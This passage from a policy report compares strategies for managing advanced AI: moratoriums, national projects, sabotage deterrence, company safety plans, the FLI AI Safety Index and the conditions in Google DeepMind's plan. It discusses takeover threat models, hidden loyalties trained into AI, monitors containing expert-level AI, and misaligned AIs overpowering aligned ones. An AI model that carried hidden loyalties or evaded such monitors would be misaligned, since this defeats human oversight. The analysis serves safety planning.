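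AI systems could also refuse to help the coalition stay in power, as Anthropic wants Claude to do, provided outsiders could check that nobody had trained hidden loyalties into the systems.

The coalition could also transfer power in stages, such as by giving other countries a share of the keys to its data centres in the second year and a veto over large training runs in the fifth. If it missed an early deadline, the other countries would find out while they could still respond. They would need their own engineers and chips, or they would still depend on the coalition after it formally gave up control.

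All these measures work better if other countries keep some means of punishing the coalition, such as nuclear weapons or control of an essential part of the chip supply. But countries strong enough to make the coalition keep its promise may also be strong enough to break the moratorium. The coalition would therefore have to accept imperfect control of AI during the ten years if it wanted other countries to believe its promise to give up that control.

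## How the axes combine

The table below, which is this report's own synthesis, places eight proposals on all three axes. It divides the question of who secures the exit into who starts the plan, who builds the AI, and who enforces the result. A question mark follows each uncertain entry.

| Proposal | Who starts it | Who builds the AI | Who enforces it | Prerequisite | Polarity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
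| Global moratorium | Major governments | Nobody, above the threshold | An international body or the major powers | Coordination | One regime for AI, several powers otherwise (?) |
| National project | One government | Companies under its direction | The same government | Alignment and a large lead (?) | One |
| Sabotage deterrence | Rival states | Those states or their companies | Each state against the others | A clear view of rival projects (?) | Several (?) |
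| Cooperative Development | Governments and companies | Regulated companies | National regulators | Alignment (?) | Several |
| Company-led, AI-assisted alignment | One company | The company and its AI | Nobody (?) | Alignment | Unstated |
| AI leviathan | The first developer or a group of states | Whoever starts it | The AI | Alignment | One |
| Defensive acceleration | Funders, governments and companies | Many developers | Mostly local authorities (?) | Defense | Many |
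| Pacing agreed among companies | Leading companies | The same companies | Outside evaluators (?) | Coordination | Unstated |

Some entries are doubtful because the proposal could be classified either way. A moratorium creates a single regime only if its strongest members can't simply leave. A national project may not need a large lead. Parikh writes in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* that dominance could also work if AI is easy to control, or if AI improves so fast that a small lead soon becomes a big advantage. But such fast progress would leave less time to check that the AI is safe.

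Sabotage deterrence fits none of the three usual prerequisites, unless it requires coordination. It might, because states need to see what their rivals are doing, and Barnett and Scher think this may take substantial cooperation between many countries. Its polarity is also uncertain, because deterrence may keep several powers in place only for a while. Cooperative Development needs aligned AI to deploy, but it also needs effective regulation and good defenses, so one could argue for any of the three prerequisites.

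The other doubts are about enforcement. A company that solves alignment has no authority over its rivals, though a government might step in. Local authorities can protect buildings and power grids but can't stop an attack from abroad at its source. Outside evaluators can expose a company that breaks a pacing agreement but have no power to make it comply.

### Which combinations make sense

The enforcer largely determines the polarity, because anyone who can stop every dangerous AI project already has decisive power over AI. Plans enforced by one government or one AI end with one centre of power, while plans in which states restrain each other end with several. The two company plans have no enforcer with real authority and also leave the final distribution of power open. A company that wants to avoid concentrating power therefore has to decide who will enforce its plan.

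An exit run by AI depends on alignment. If the AI that makes the decisive choices has the wrong goals and nobody can overrule it, a treaty or a good vaccine won't compensate. Alignment doesn't imply that AI runs the exit, since a state or a company could also use aligned AI.

With three kinds of actor (states, companies and AI systems), three prerequisites (alignment, coordination and defense), and either one or several centres of power, there are 18 possible combinations. Four are incoherent because an AI system secures the exit but the prerequisite is coordination or defense instead of alignment. Countries might still sign a treaty before they build the AI, but the AI would have to be aligned before it took over.

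Other coherent combinations are missing from the table. In one, a single company supplies all the world's defensive systems and stops anyone else from building their own. None of the eight proposals recommends this, probably because people who put defense first tend to distrust concentrated power. In another, several aligned AIs restrain one another. Turchin and colleagues included such a network among their global solutions in 2019.

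Two plans can also share an endgame but conflict on the route to it. A negotiated moratorium and a victorious American project could both end with a single regime that blocks dangerous AI everywhere. But the moratorium requires China's consent from the start, while the project tries to make that consent unnecessary. Cutting off China's supply of chips might help the project, but it could also persuade China that the United States isn't serious about a treaty.

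People who disagree about the endgame can also need the same measures. A permanent ban and a 20-year pause would both require inspectors, chip controls and an agreement between the major powers, so their supporters could work together for years before the disagreement mattered.

### Switching from one plan to another

A poor first choice matters less if a country can easily change plans. Martin and colleagues think a country could move fairly easily from Cooperative Development to a moratorium, but would find it hard to leave Strategic Advantage. Moving from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage seems infeasible to them.

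The first of these moves is relatively easy because regulators can tighten rules they already have. If the law requires safety tests for the largest models, a government can extend the tests to smaller ones and raise the standard until no dangerous model passes.

However, this only stops developers in that country. A global moratorium also needs an agreement with other countries, and switching to one is easiest in the early years. Verification will become harder. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, points out that China is learning to make its own chips and that there will be many more chips to track down. He also expects AI companies to be extremely powerful by then and to lobby hard against switching off their hardware. Cooperative Development could make the switch even harder, since it encourages people to rely on AI and may allow developers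 to publish models that nobody can recall.

Cooperative Development can also turn into Strategic Advantage without anyone planning it. Martin and colleagues warn that this could happen if the leading companies are all in one country and their partnership with its government gradually becomes government control.

Leaving Strategic Advantage is hard because the strategy damages the trust that any agreement would need. A government that has spent years trying to dominate its rivals can't easily convince them that it now wants a treaty. Marsh adds that the negotiators would face higher stakes and have less reliable information. The project's leaders would also have to recognise that their strategy was too dangerous, and then they might have to give up their own power.

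Barnett and Scher suggest treating failures on easier problems as warnings. If developers can't make a model resist jailbreaks, for instance, they will probably also fail to give it more complicated safety properties. A project could decide in advance which results would make it stop and who could give the order. This would help, but leaders who thought they were about to win could still ignore the results.

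A country racing to build AI through a national project might still be able to switch to a halt, for two reasons. The project might have merged most of the country's AI developers, so there would be fewer to stop. Hostile powers have also limited an arms race before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, but that was 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and an AI race might be over much sooner. Changing course is hardest while the race is still close, because a project that had already won could impose a halt without needing anyone's trust.

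Moving from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage looks infeasible because a working moratorium removes the lead the strategy relies on. Every country stays below the same threshold, and inspectors would probably notice if one started to race. This is a good argument against any government planning to use a moratorium as a step towards dominance.

A moratorium doesn't necessarily protect the world from a race. If the agreement collapsed, several countries might resume the race almost level, with large stocks of chips, and none would have the lead it needed to be careful. Barnett and Scher also think that an international agreement could give way to mutual sabotage if one side caught the other cheating. A moratorium therefore needs a plan for its failure, such as a smaller agreement that would remain in force.

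### Policies that help several plans

People who can't choose a plan can look for policies that help under most of them. Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of their nine visions. Judging by the table, this seems to be because theft would take away the lead of a national project or a careful company, let a criminal attack before defenders were ready, and give a forbidden model to someone outside a moratorium.

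Sabotage deterrence needs projects to stay vulnerable to rival states, so it helps to treat "better cybersecurity" as two policies. Security against criminals is useful in all eight proposals, while security against foreign intelligence services is useful in most of them but could make sabotage deterrence fail. Marsh lists data centres that can resist state attacks among the policies he is less sure about, although he thinks they would massively reduce the risk of theft.

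Delaney and colleagues found that the value of a larger American lead over China depends more on the plan. Its effect on a moratorium is uncertain even if the only goal is to get a deal. As Marsh explains, a larger lead makes China's alternative to a deal worse, which should make China more willing to sign. But it also makes the American alternative better, which may make the United States less willing.

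For example, suppose a deal is worth 50 to each country, and a new policy makes racing worth 15 more to the United States and 15 less to China. If racing was previously worth 40 to each, both would have signed, but the United States now expects 55 from racing and refuses. China might save the deal by offering better terms, but only if it knew how much the United States wanted. The same policy would make a deal possible if racing was previously worth 30 to the United States and 60 to China. China would have refused before the policy, but racing is now worth 45 to each, so both sign.

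Knowing the size of the American lead in AI is useful under more plans than increasing it. Barnett and Scher list research questions that would help in all four of their scenarios, including how to measure the lead, forecast AI capabilities, protect research secrets and respond to an emergency. Whichever plan a government prefers, it needs to know the size of the lead to decide whether it can slow down without being overtaken.

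Marsh's own two main priorities are a government that understands AI and preparation for a deal with China. For the first, he proposes a temporary committee of both houses of Congress that could question company leaders under subpoena. For the second, he wants a registry of who owns advanced chips and where they are, and a ready-made way to convert data centres so that they can run approved AI models but can't train new ones. The conversion would let companies keep earning money from existing models during a halt, which should reduce their opposition.

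These proposals seem useful under most plans, but a register of a rival's chips is also a list of targets for sabotage, and officials who understand AI better might use that knowledge to take control of it. Marsh acknowledges the second danger but considers it minor compared with the danger of an uninformed government.

It also matters whose interests a policy is meant to serve. CFG assessed its twenty options for Europe on urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance in its five scenarios. One of its three aims is to make Europe more competitive. That might benefit Europe in every scenario but still make a global moratorium harder, if it added another serious competitor to the race.

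### A portfolio or a single plan

Since nobody knows how hard alignment is or how much time is left, it seems sensible to support several plans at once. Some work combines easily. For example, a foundation can fund both alignment research and better ways to verify a treaty.

A portfolio gives less protection if its plans can all fail for the same reason. Barnett and Scher make this criticism of strategies that combine American dominance, defensive technology and an international agreement that allows AI development to continue. All three depend on alignment being relatively easy. Suppose each has a 50% chance of working. If the chances were independent, at least one would work about 88% of the time. But if alignment has only a 60% chance of being easy enough, and all three fail when it isn't, the portfolio can't do better than 60%. Preparing for a moratorium would help more than adding another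 plan that depends on alignment being easy.

Hedging can also backfire when plans only work above a certain scale. If two plans each need $60 million and donors have $100 million, splitting the money equally makes both fail. Moratoriums have a similar problem because, as Martin and colleagues point out, a partial slowdown could be worse than none if it mainly slows the most careful developers, who would then lose their chance to build defenses first.

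The most serious problem arises when rivals can see the hedge. A government might prefer a treaty but prepare to race in case the talks fail. Its rival could see new data centres and plans for cyberattacks as the real strategy, especially if the government would be much better off winning. The rival then prepares too, and the talks become more likely to fail. Hedges such as air filters and private research into verification don't have this effect.

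A portfolio of plans makes more sense for the field as a whole than for a government. Different organisations can each commit to one plan and become good at it, as long as they know where their work conflicts. A government eventually has to choose between a treaty and a bid for dominance, because openly pursuing dominance undermines a treaty. Until then, it should favour steps it can reverse, and it can name in advance the evidence that would make it change course, such as AI that fully automates AI research.

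Waiting also has drawbacks, because some options expire. A halt will be harder to verify once many more chips are unrecorded, so a government that puts off the decision may lose that option without meaning to. Marsh proposes that the United States and China begin by agreeing to be open about their AI progress and to let each other verify their large data centres. This would not limit either country's AI development, and it would make a stricter agreement easier to reach if they later decided they needed one.

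## The claim that no credible plan exists

Critics have said since at least 2022 that nobody has a credible plan for advanced AI. This claim has four possible meanings, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Nobody has written a plan down | What companies and researchers have published |
| No plan is detailed enough to test | Whether a plan names actors, dates and conditions that outsiders can check |
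| No plan would probably work, even if people followed it | How likely the plan's conditions are to hold together |
| People are unlikely to follow any of the plans | The conduct of companies and governments |

A single published plan is enough to refute the claim that nobody has written one down. However detailed it is, it doesn't refute the claims that no plan would work or that no promising plan is politically possible.

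### How the claim began

In December 2022, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind, on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to each work out an alignment plan and announce it. Yudkowsky and Soares praised OpenAI for having published one that year, although they disagreed with its proposal to use AI to align AI. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no secret plan, good or bad.

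Bensinger explained that a written plan puts a project's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions and see what has to change when new evidence arrives. The plan could branch where the company was uncertain, and the company could keep sensitive details private. One commenter would have been very surprised to learn that either company had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if neither had a shared view or a clear document. Yudkowsky and the commenter could both have been right, since a company can think hard about strategy without settling on one.

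Yudkowsky made a much broader claim in *TIME* on 29 March 2023, writing "There is no plan." He repeated that DeepMind had none, and he thought that hearing OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work should make any sensible person panic. Four months earlier he had praised OpenAI for stating the same intention. He was consistent, because by "plan" he now meant a way to survive superhuman AI, and he expected OpenAI's approach to fail. But a reader who took "There is no plan" literally would have concluded that nobody had written one down.

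He expected failure because he thought people would get only one attempt, with nobody left to learn from it if it went wrong. It took more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

The Future of Life Institute has since graded AI companies on their safety practices in an index that comes out twice a year. The Winter 2025 edition covered the companies' strategies for existential safety, and no company got better than a C+ overall.

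In *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander made the same complaint about the political debate, writing that "nobody has a plan" in case AI turns out to be as powerful as some forecasters expect. He was referring to people who suggest regulating a little more, regulating a little less, or reacting to events as they come. His post introduced a very long document, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he had helped write, so he clearly didn't mean that no written plan existed.

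### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) provides the most systematic evidence about companies' plans. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the domains they knew best. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the Institute averaged their grades.

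The table combines the grades with what the Institute's researchers recorded about each company's strategy.

| Company | Existential safety | Overall | Strategy for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ | None explicit, but regular updates to research and planning |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | None explicit, but regular updates to research and planning |
| Google DeepMind | D | C | None explicit, but regular updates to research and planning |
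| Meta | F | D+ | None found, though the company has begun to address loss of control |
| Z.ai | F | D- | None public; the company says it has an internal one |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | None public |
| xAI | F | F | None found; early efforts with no sign of progress since |
| DeepSeek | F | F | None public |
| Mistral | F | F | None public |

The Institute's text doesn't quite match its table. According to the text, no company exceeds a C- in existential safety, but the top grade in the table is a D+. The text also gives OpenAI a C+ overall in one place, while the table gives it a C. The table is probably right, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires, and the table rounds other companies' scores down too.

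"No explicit strategy" is also easy to misread, because the Institute was looking for much more than a written plan. Its researchers knew that Google DeepMind had one, since the company's long technical plan is among the documents the Institute lists. Under the indicator "Existential Safety Strategy", a company should have a detailed technical agenda that is highly likely to solve alignment and control very soon. It should also have criteria for halting development, a roadmap for defending itself against state-backed hackers, and protocols to stop insiders from using superintelligence to seize political power. The company should also explain how people would share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

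Even a very detailed plan can fall short of this standard, because it also has to be likely to work. The low grades are therefore some evidence both that the companies' plans lack detail and that they would fail, but they don't distinguish between the two. The domain's three other indicators cover internal monitoring, a company's own safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers put the three leading companies ahead of the rest because of their research, not their strategies.

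The Institute campaigns on this issue. One of its indicators, in a different domain, is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The reviewers are independent of the companies, but their grades are expert judgements. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

Documents that mainly recommend actions to governments don't count towards the strategy indicator. This makes sense in a comparison of companies, but it means the index can't show whether anyone has a good plan for the world. A company might reasonably believe only a treaty could make superintelligence safe, but it would get no credit under this indicator for describing one.

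### Plans that outsiders can test

BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan?* says that a plan should explain "who does what, when, how and why", and finds that most AI safety plans are utopian or vague, or leave out the hard parts. The leading companies' safety frameworks meet only part of this standard. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) explains that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards if they find any. But it is much less clear what they would do if no safeguard was good enough, particularly since all three have weakened their promises to pause.

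The companies' statements about a general pause have a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute notes that, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing if well-resourced companies in several countries all stopped together on terms they could verify. Neither specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so by BlueDot's standard they have set conditions for a plan but have not provided one.

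In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz praises Google DeepMind for publishing a 145-page technical plan that explains its reasoning and answers objections. He argues that a public plan, even a bad one, is better than a secret one. Critics can then dispute particular assumptions, as he did with the assumption that AI won't improve in sudden jumps. He thought the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like jumps from outside. *On Google's Safety Plan* also records a defense of the plan, which was that the approach should be able to handle even larger jumps, and that a release can surprise users even if its developer saw steady progress, though the assumption could still be wrong.

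The exchange shows that outsiders can examine the plan, but they would need to know much more to test it properly. To judge whether the jumps in hacking ability in April 2026 were too sudden for Google's approach, they would need to know how large a jump the approach can handle, and they would need data that only developers have.

AI 2040: Plan A gives outsiders more to check. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an attempt to work out how to implement an old and simple idea, an arms control deal. Under the plan, as summarised in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side could audit. The authors estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips and would need one or two years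 to get the monitoring technology ready. They also estimate that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

Each of these figures could be wrong, but people could check them before relying on them. For example, a government could try to trace a sample of chips from the manufacturers' sales records and see how many it found. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, readers have already disputed particular steps of the plan. One argued that somebody could publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, so the plan should restrict research publication. Another pointed out that the plan already includes substantial efforts to slow such progress. A third asked what would stop the two governments from secretly running the algorithm if both knew it. These objections concern specific mechanisms,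 so nobody could have raised them against a plan to "solve alignment somehow".

It is no longer true that nobody has written a plan down, or that every plan is too vague to test. Both claims still hold for several large companies, and the complaint about detail also has some force for short timelines. *What's the short timeline plan?* finds some of the published lists of ideas insufficient for the stakes, but acknowledges that they were probably never meant as full plans.

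### Eight conditions in Google's plan

A detailed plan can fail because too many things have to go right. This is the argument of Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, who considers Google's plan of April 2025 the best from any leading company. He drafted the post soon after that plan appeared and isn't sure how far the companies' plans have changed since. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions and adds that there are many more:

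1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to make them safe.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
5. Researchers can align the AI that helps them with alignment, or can easily spot that it is misaligned, or can use it safely without aligning it.
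6. Google will spend enough computing power on alignment, even if something else is more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
8. AI that falls short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

Dickens argues that if any one of these eight conditions is false, the plan fails. He gives no probabilities, but if each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold would be about 43% (0.9^8). At 95% each, it would be 66%, and at 80%, 17%. For the plan to have a 90% chance of success, each condition would need an almost 99% chance of holding.

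The argument is a useful warning against confidence in a plan that needs many steps to succeed, even if each step is likely. But it can make almost any plan look hopeless, because a critic can always divide the steps more finely. Dividing a step doesn't make it less likely to succeed, so the plan's estimated chance of success falls only if the critic forgets that the smaller steps tend to succeed or fail together.

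### Correlation and fallback routes

Google's conditions are probably related. If AI improves gradually, researchers will have more time to respond, and their tests are less likely to miss something dangerous. Suppose there is an 80% chance that progress is gradual and each condition has a 98% chance of holding, and a 20% chance that it is sudden and each has only a 58% chance. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but if the conditions are independent within each scenario, all eight hold about 68% of the time. If they always held or failed together, the figure would be 90%. It could also be lower than the 43% for fully independent conditions. If no two conditions ever failed at the same time, one would fail 80% of the time, and the plan would succeed only 20% of the time.

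Fallback routes also help. The fifth condition already contains three alternatives, any one of which would be enough. Dickens wants more fallbacks, at every level of a plan. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* gives Google's two lines of defense against misalignment as an example.

A fallback for the whole plan could be a halt or help from a different kind of AI. If it worked half the time after the main plan failed, it would raise the chance of success from 43% to about 72%. But people have to notice the failure in time to switch. Outsiders might notice that Google was spending too little on alignment, but a test could miss a dangerous capability without anyone realizing until the model used it. If people noticed only half the failures in time, the same fallback would raise the chance of success to just 57%.

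Correlation makes a chain of conditions more likely to hold, but it makes fallbacks less useful because plans that share an assumption can fail together. Dickens therefore calls for plans that cover different circumstances, and suggests that governments require companies to have a plan for each speed of AI progress. He considers Barnett and Scher's four scenarios the broadest published attempt at this.

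He also reads their analysis as showing that an Off Switch and Halt depends on the fewest conditions. He qualifies this in a footnote, adding that what matters is the chance of all the conditions holding together. If a halt needed only the consent of the major powers, and the chance of that were 10%, it would still be less likely to succeed than a plan with eight independent conditions at 90% each.

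Google's plan could be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible, because every step must succeed. This argument from conjunction doesn't prove that the plan would fail. The index reviewers were harsher, on different grounds, and one of them called Anthropic's approach "sensible but entirely inadequate". No company has published a figure that would settle whether its plan is credible. The Future of Life Institute looked for quantitative limits on the risk of losing control of AI and found none at the nine companies.

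### Improving the odds without a full plan

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, denies that people need a complete plan to have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover. In *Success without dignity*, he imagines a future in which the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries, and he still puts that chance at more than 10%.

His story has two stages. In the first, developers build AI at roughly human level, and alignment at that level turns out to be easy, or easy enough for simple countermeasures. For example, they might train "AI watchdogs" to find evidence that other AIs are dangerous, and have people check some of the accusations in depth. In the second stage, large numbers of aligned AIs help stop more dangerous ones. They might find a cheap way to align stronger systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring.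 They might also get so good at finding and fixing security flaws that people can contain even very capable AI.

Karnofsky considers three objections: that AI could quickly become much more powerful than its supervisors, that even human-level AI might need ambitious goals of its own, and that a few misaligned AIs could defeat many aligned ones. He finds all three plausible but thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. The argument from conjunction applies here too. If the objections were independent and each had a 40% chance of being right, there would be only about a 22% chance that all three were wrong. That is consistent with his claim that the chance of success is above 10%, but success would still be unlikely.

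He doesn't want anyone to relax, because he thinks that when the outcome is uncertain, "every little bit" of alignment research, monitoring or security improves the odds. He compares AI safety measures to a bed net with holes, which may still prevent malaria. Someone who thinks the chance of success is practically zero will disagree, because a small improvement would leave it practically zero.

The arithmetic of the eight conditions supports him. Raising one of them from 90% to 95% lifts the chance of success from 43% to 45%, and whoever does that work doesn't need a plan for the other seven. But a plan makes it easier to choose which condition to work on, and people who improve whichever is most convenient may never find the weakest. If one condition had a 50% chance and the other seven each had 90%, the overall chance would be 24%, and adding five points to the weak condition would help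 almost twice as much as adding five points to a strong one.

Some improvements also cost little and don't interfere with other efforts. A commenter on Dickens's post suggests paying people to write stories about well-behaved AI, hoping that models trained on them will behave better. The commenter doubts that this would achieve much, but many such measures might add up.

A related reply is that people have never had a complete plan for a major technology. Karnofsky thinks most successful human efforts look like "dumpster fires" up close, including the eradication of smallpox, recent progress in solar power and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a plan without gaps. Smallpox eradication had a clear goal and an organisation in charge, but health workers changed their methods as they learned, moving from vaccinating whole populations towards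 tracing and containing outbreaks.

They could do so because an outbreak in one country didn't end the campaign. Poor policy on solar power wastes money and time, but a government can try again. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, and the long peace is only weak evidence that the arrangements around them are safe. This reply therefore depends on whether Yudkowsky is right that the first serious mistake with superhuman AI would be the last. If smaller incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face come first, developers can learn from them and improve their methods. Otherwise they need to get the essential parts right beforehand, which requires something much closer to a plan.

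### The critics' own plans

Many people who say that companies have no credible plan would prefer a moratorium, and they have to show that their plan is credible too. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on illegal data centres. Two days later he added that he did not expect anyone to adopt this proposal, though by his account it might work if they did.

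Critics can answer that an unpopular plan may still be worth stating, because stating it could change what is popular. That is fair, but a company that expects to solve alignment with AI's help is also relying on something that hasn't happened yet. If critics can assume that governments will become wiser, they can't object in principle when companies assume that alignment research will go well. They can only argue that their own assumption is more likely to be true, or that being wrong about it would do less harm.

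*Introducing Plan A* states openly that AI 2040 assumes the American government makes good decisions, while other countries behave as they realistically would. The plan depends on at least eight conditions. The United States has to act wisely, and China has to agree. Inspectors have to find nearly all the chips, and the monitoring technology has to work. The agreement has to last for more than a decade, and nobody must discover how to build dangerous AI on a small number of hidden chips in the meantime. Guards and monitors have to contain AI as capable as the greatest human experts, and that AI has to solve alignment.

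If each of these conditions had a 90% chance of being met, the plan's chance of success would be 43%, the same as Google's. If the United States had only a 10% chance of acting wisely, that would fall to about 5%. Once the government had committed itself, though, the plan would have a 48% chance, and perhaps more if the conditions were related. Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, appears even more optimistic, since he estimates a 7% risk of takeover under his own similar Plan A. People who share his view should reject the claim that every plan would fail if followed, while those who expect alignment to take much longer can reasonably accept it.

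The claim that people are unlikely to follow the plans has the most evidence, at least for plans that demand a real sacrifice. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI development, and no leading company has given up its position for safety. A participant in a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that policymakers knew or cared about such documents. Redwood Research's playbook for a developer facing extreme risks is fairly specific, but it assumes the developer is trying to minimise them.

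Companies are more likely to follow their own plans, partly because those plans require less of them. But a safety team can write a plan that its employer never adopts. The Future of Life Institute describes Google DeepMind's technical paper as the work of the company's safety team, and Dickens's sixth condition is that Google's leaders will provide the computing power. The plans that companies could follow fairly easily depend on alignment being manageable, and the plans for very hard alignment depend on governments doing things they have so far refused to do.

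Governments could change their minds faster than researchers can solve alignment. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. AI 2040 was published partly for that reason. A government that wanted to use the plan after a serious accident would still need one or two years to prepare the monitoring technology, unless somebody had already started.
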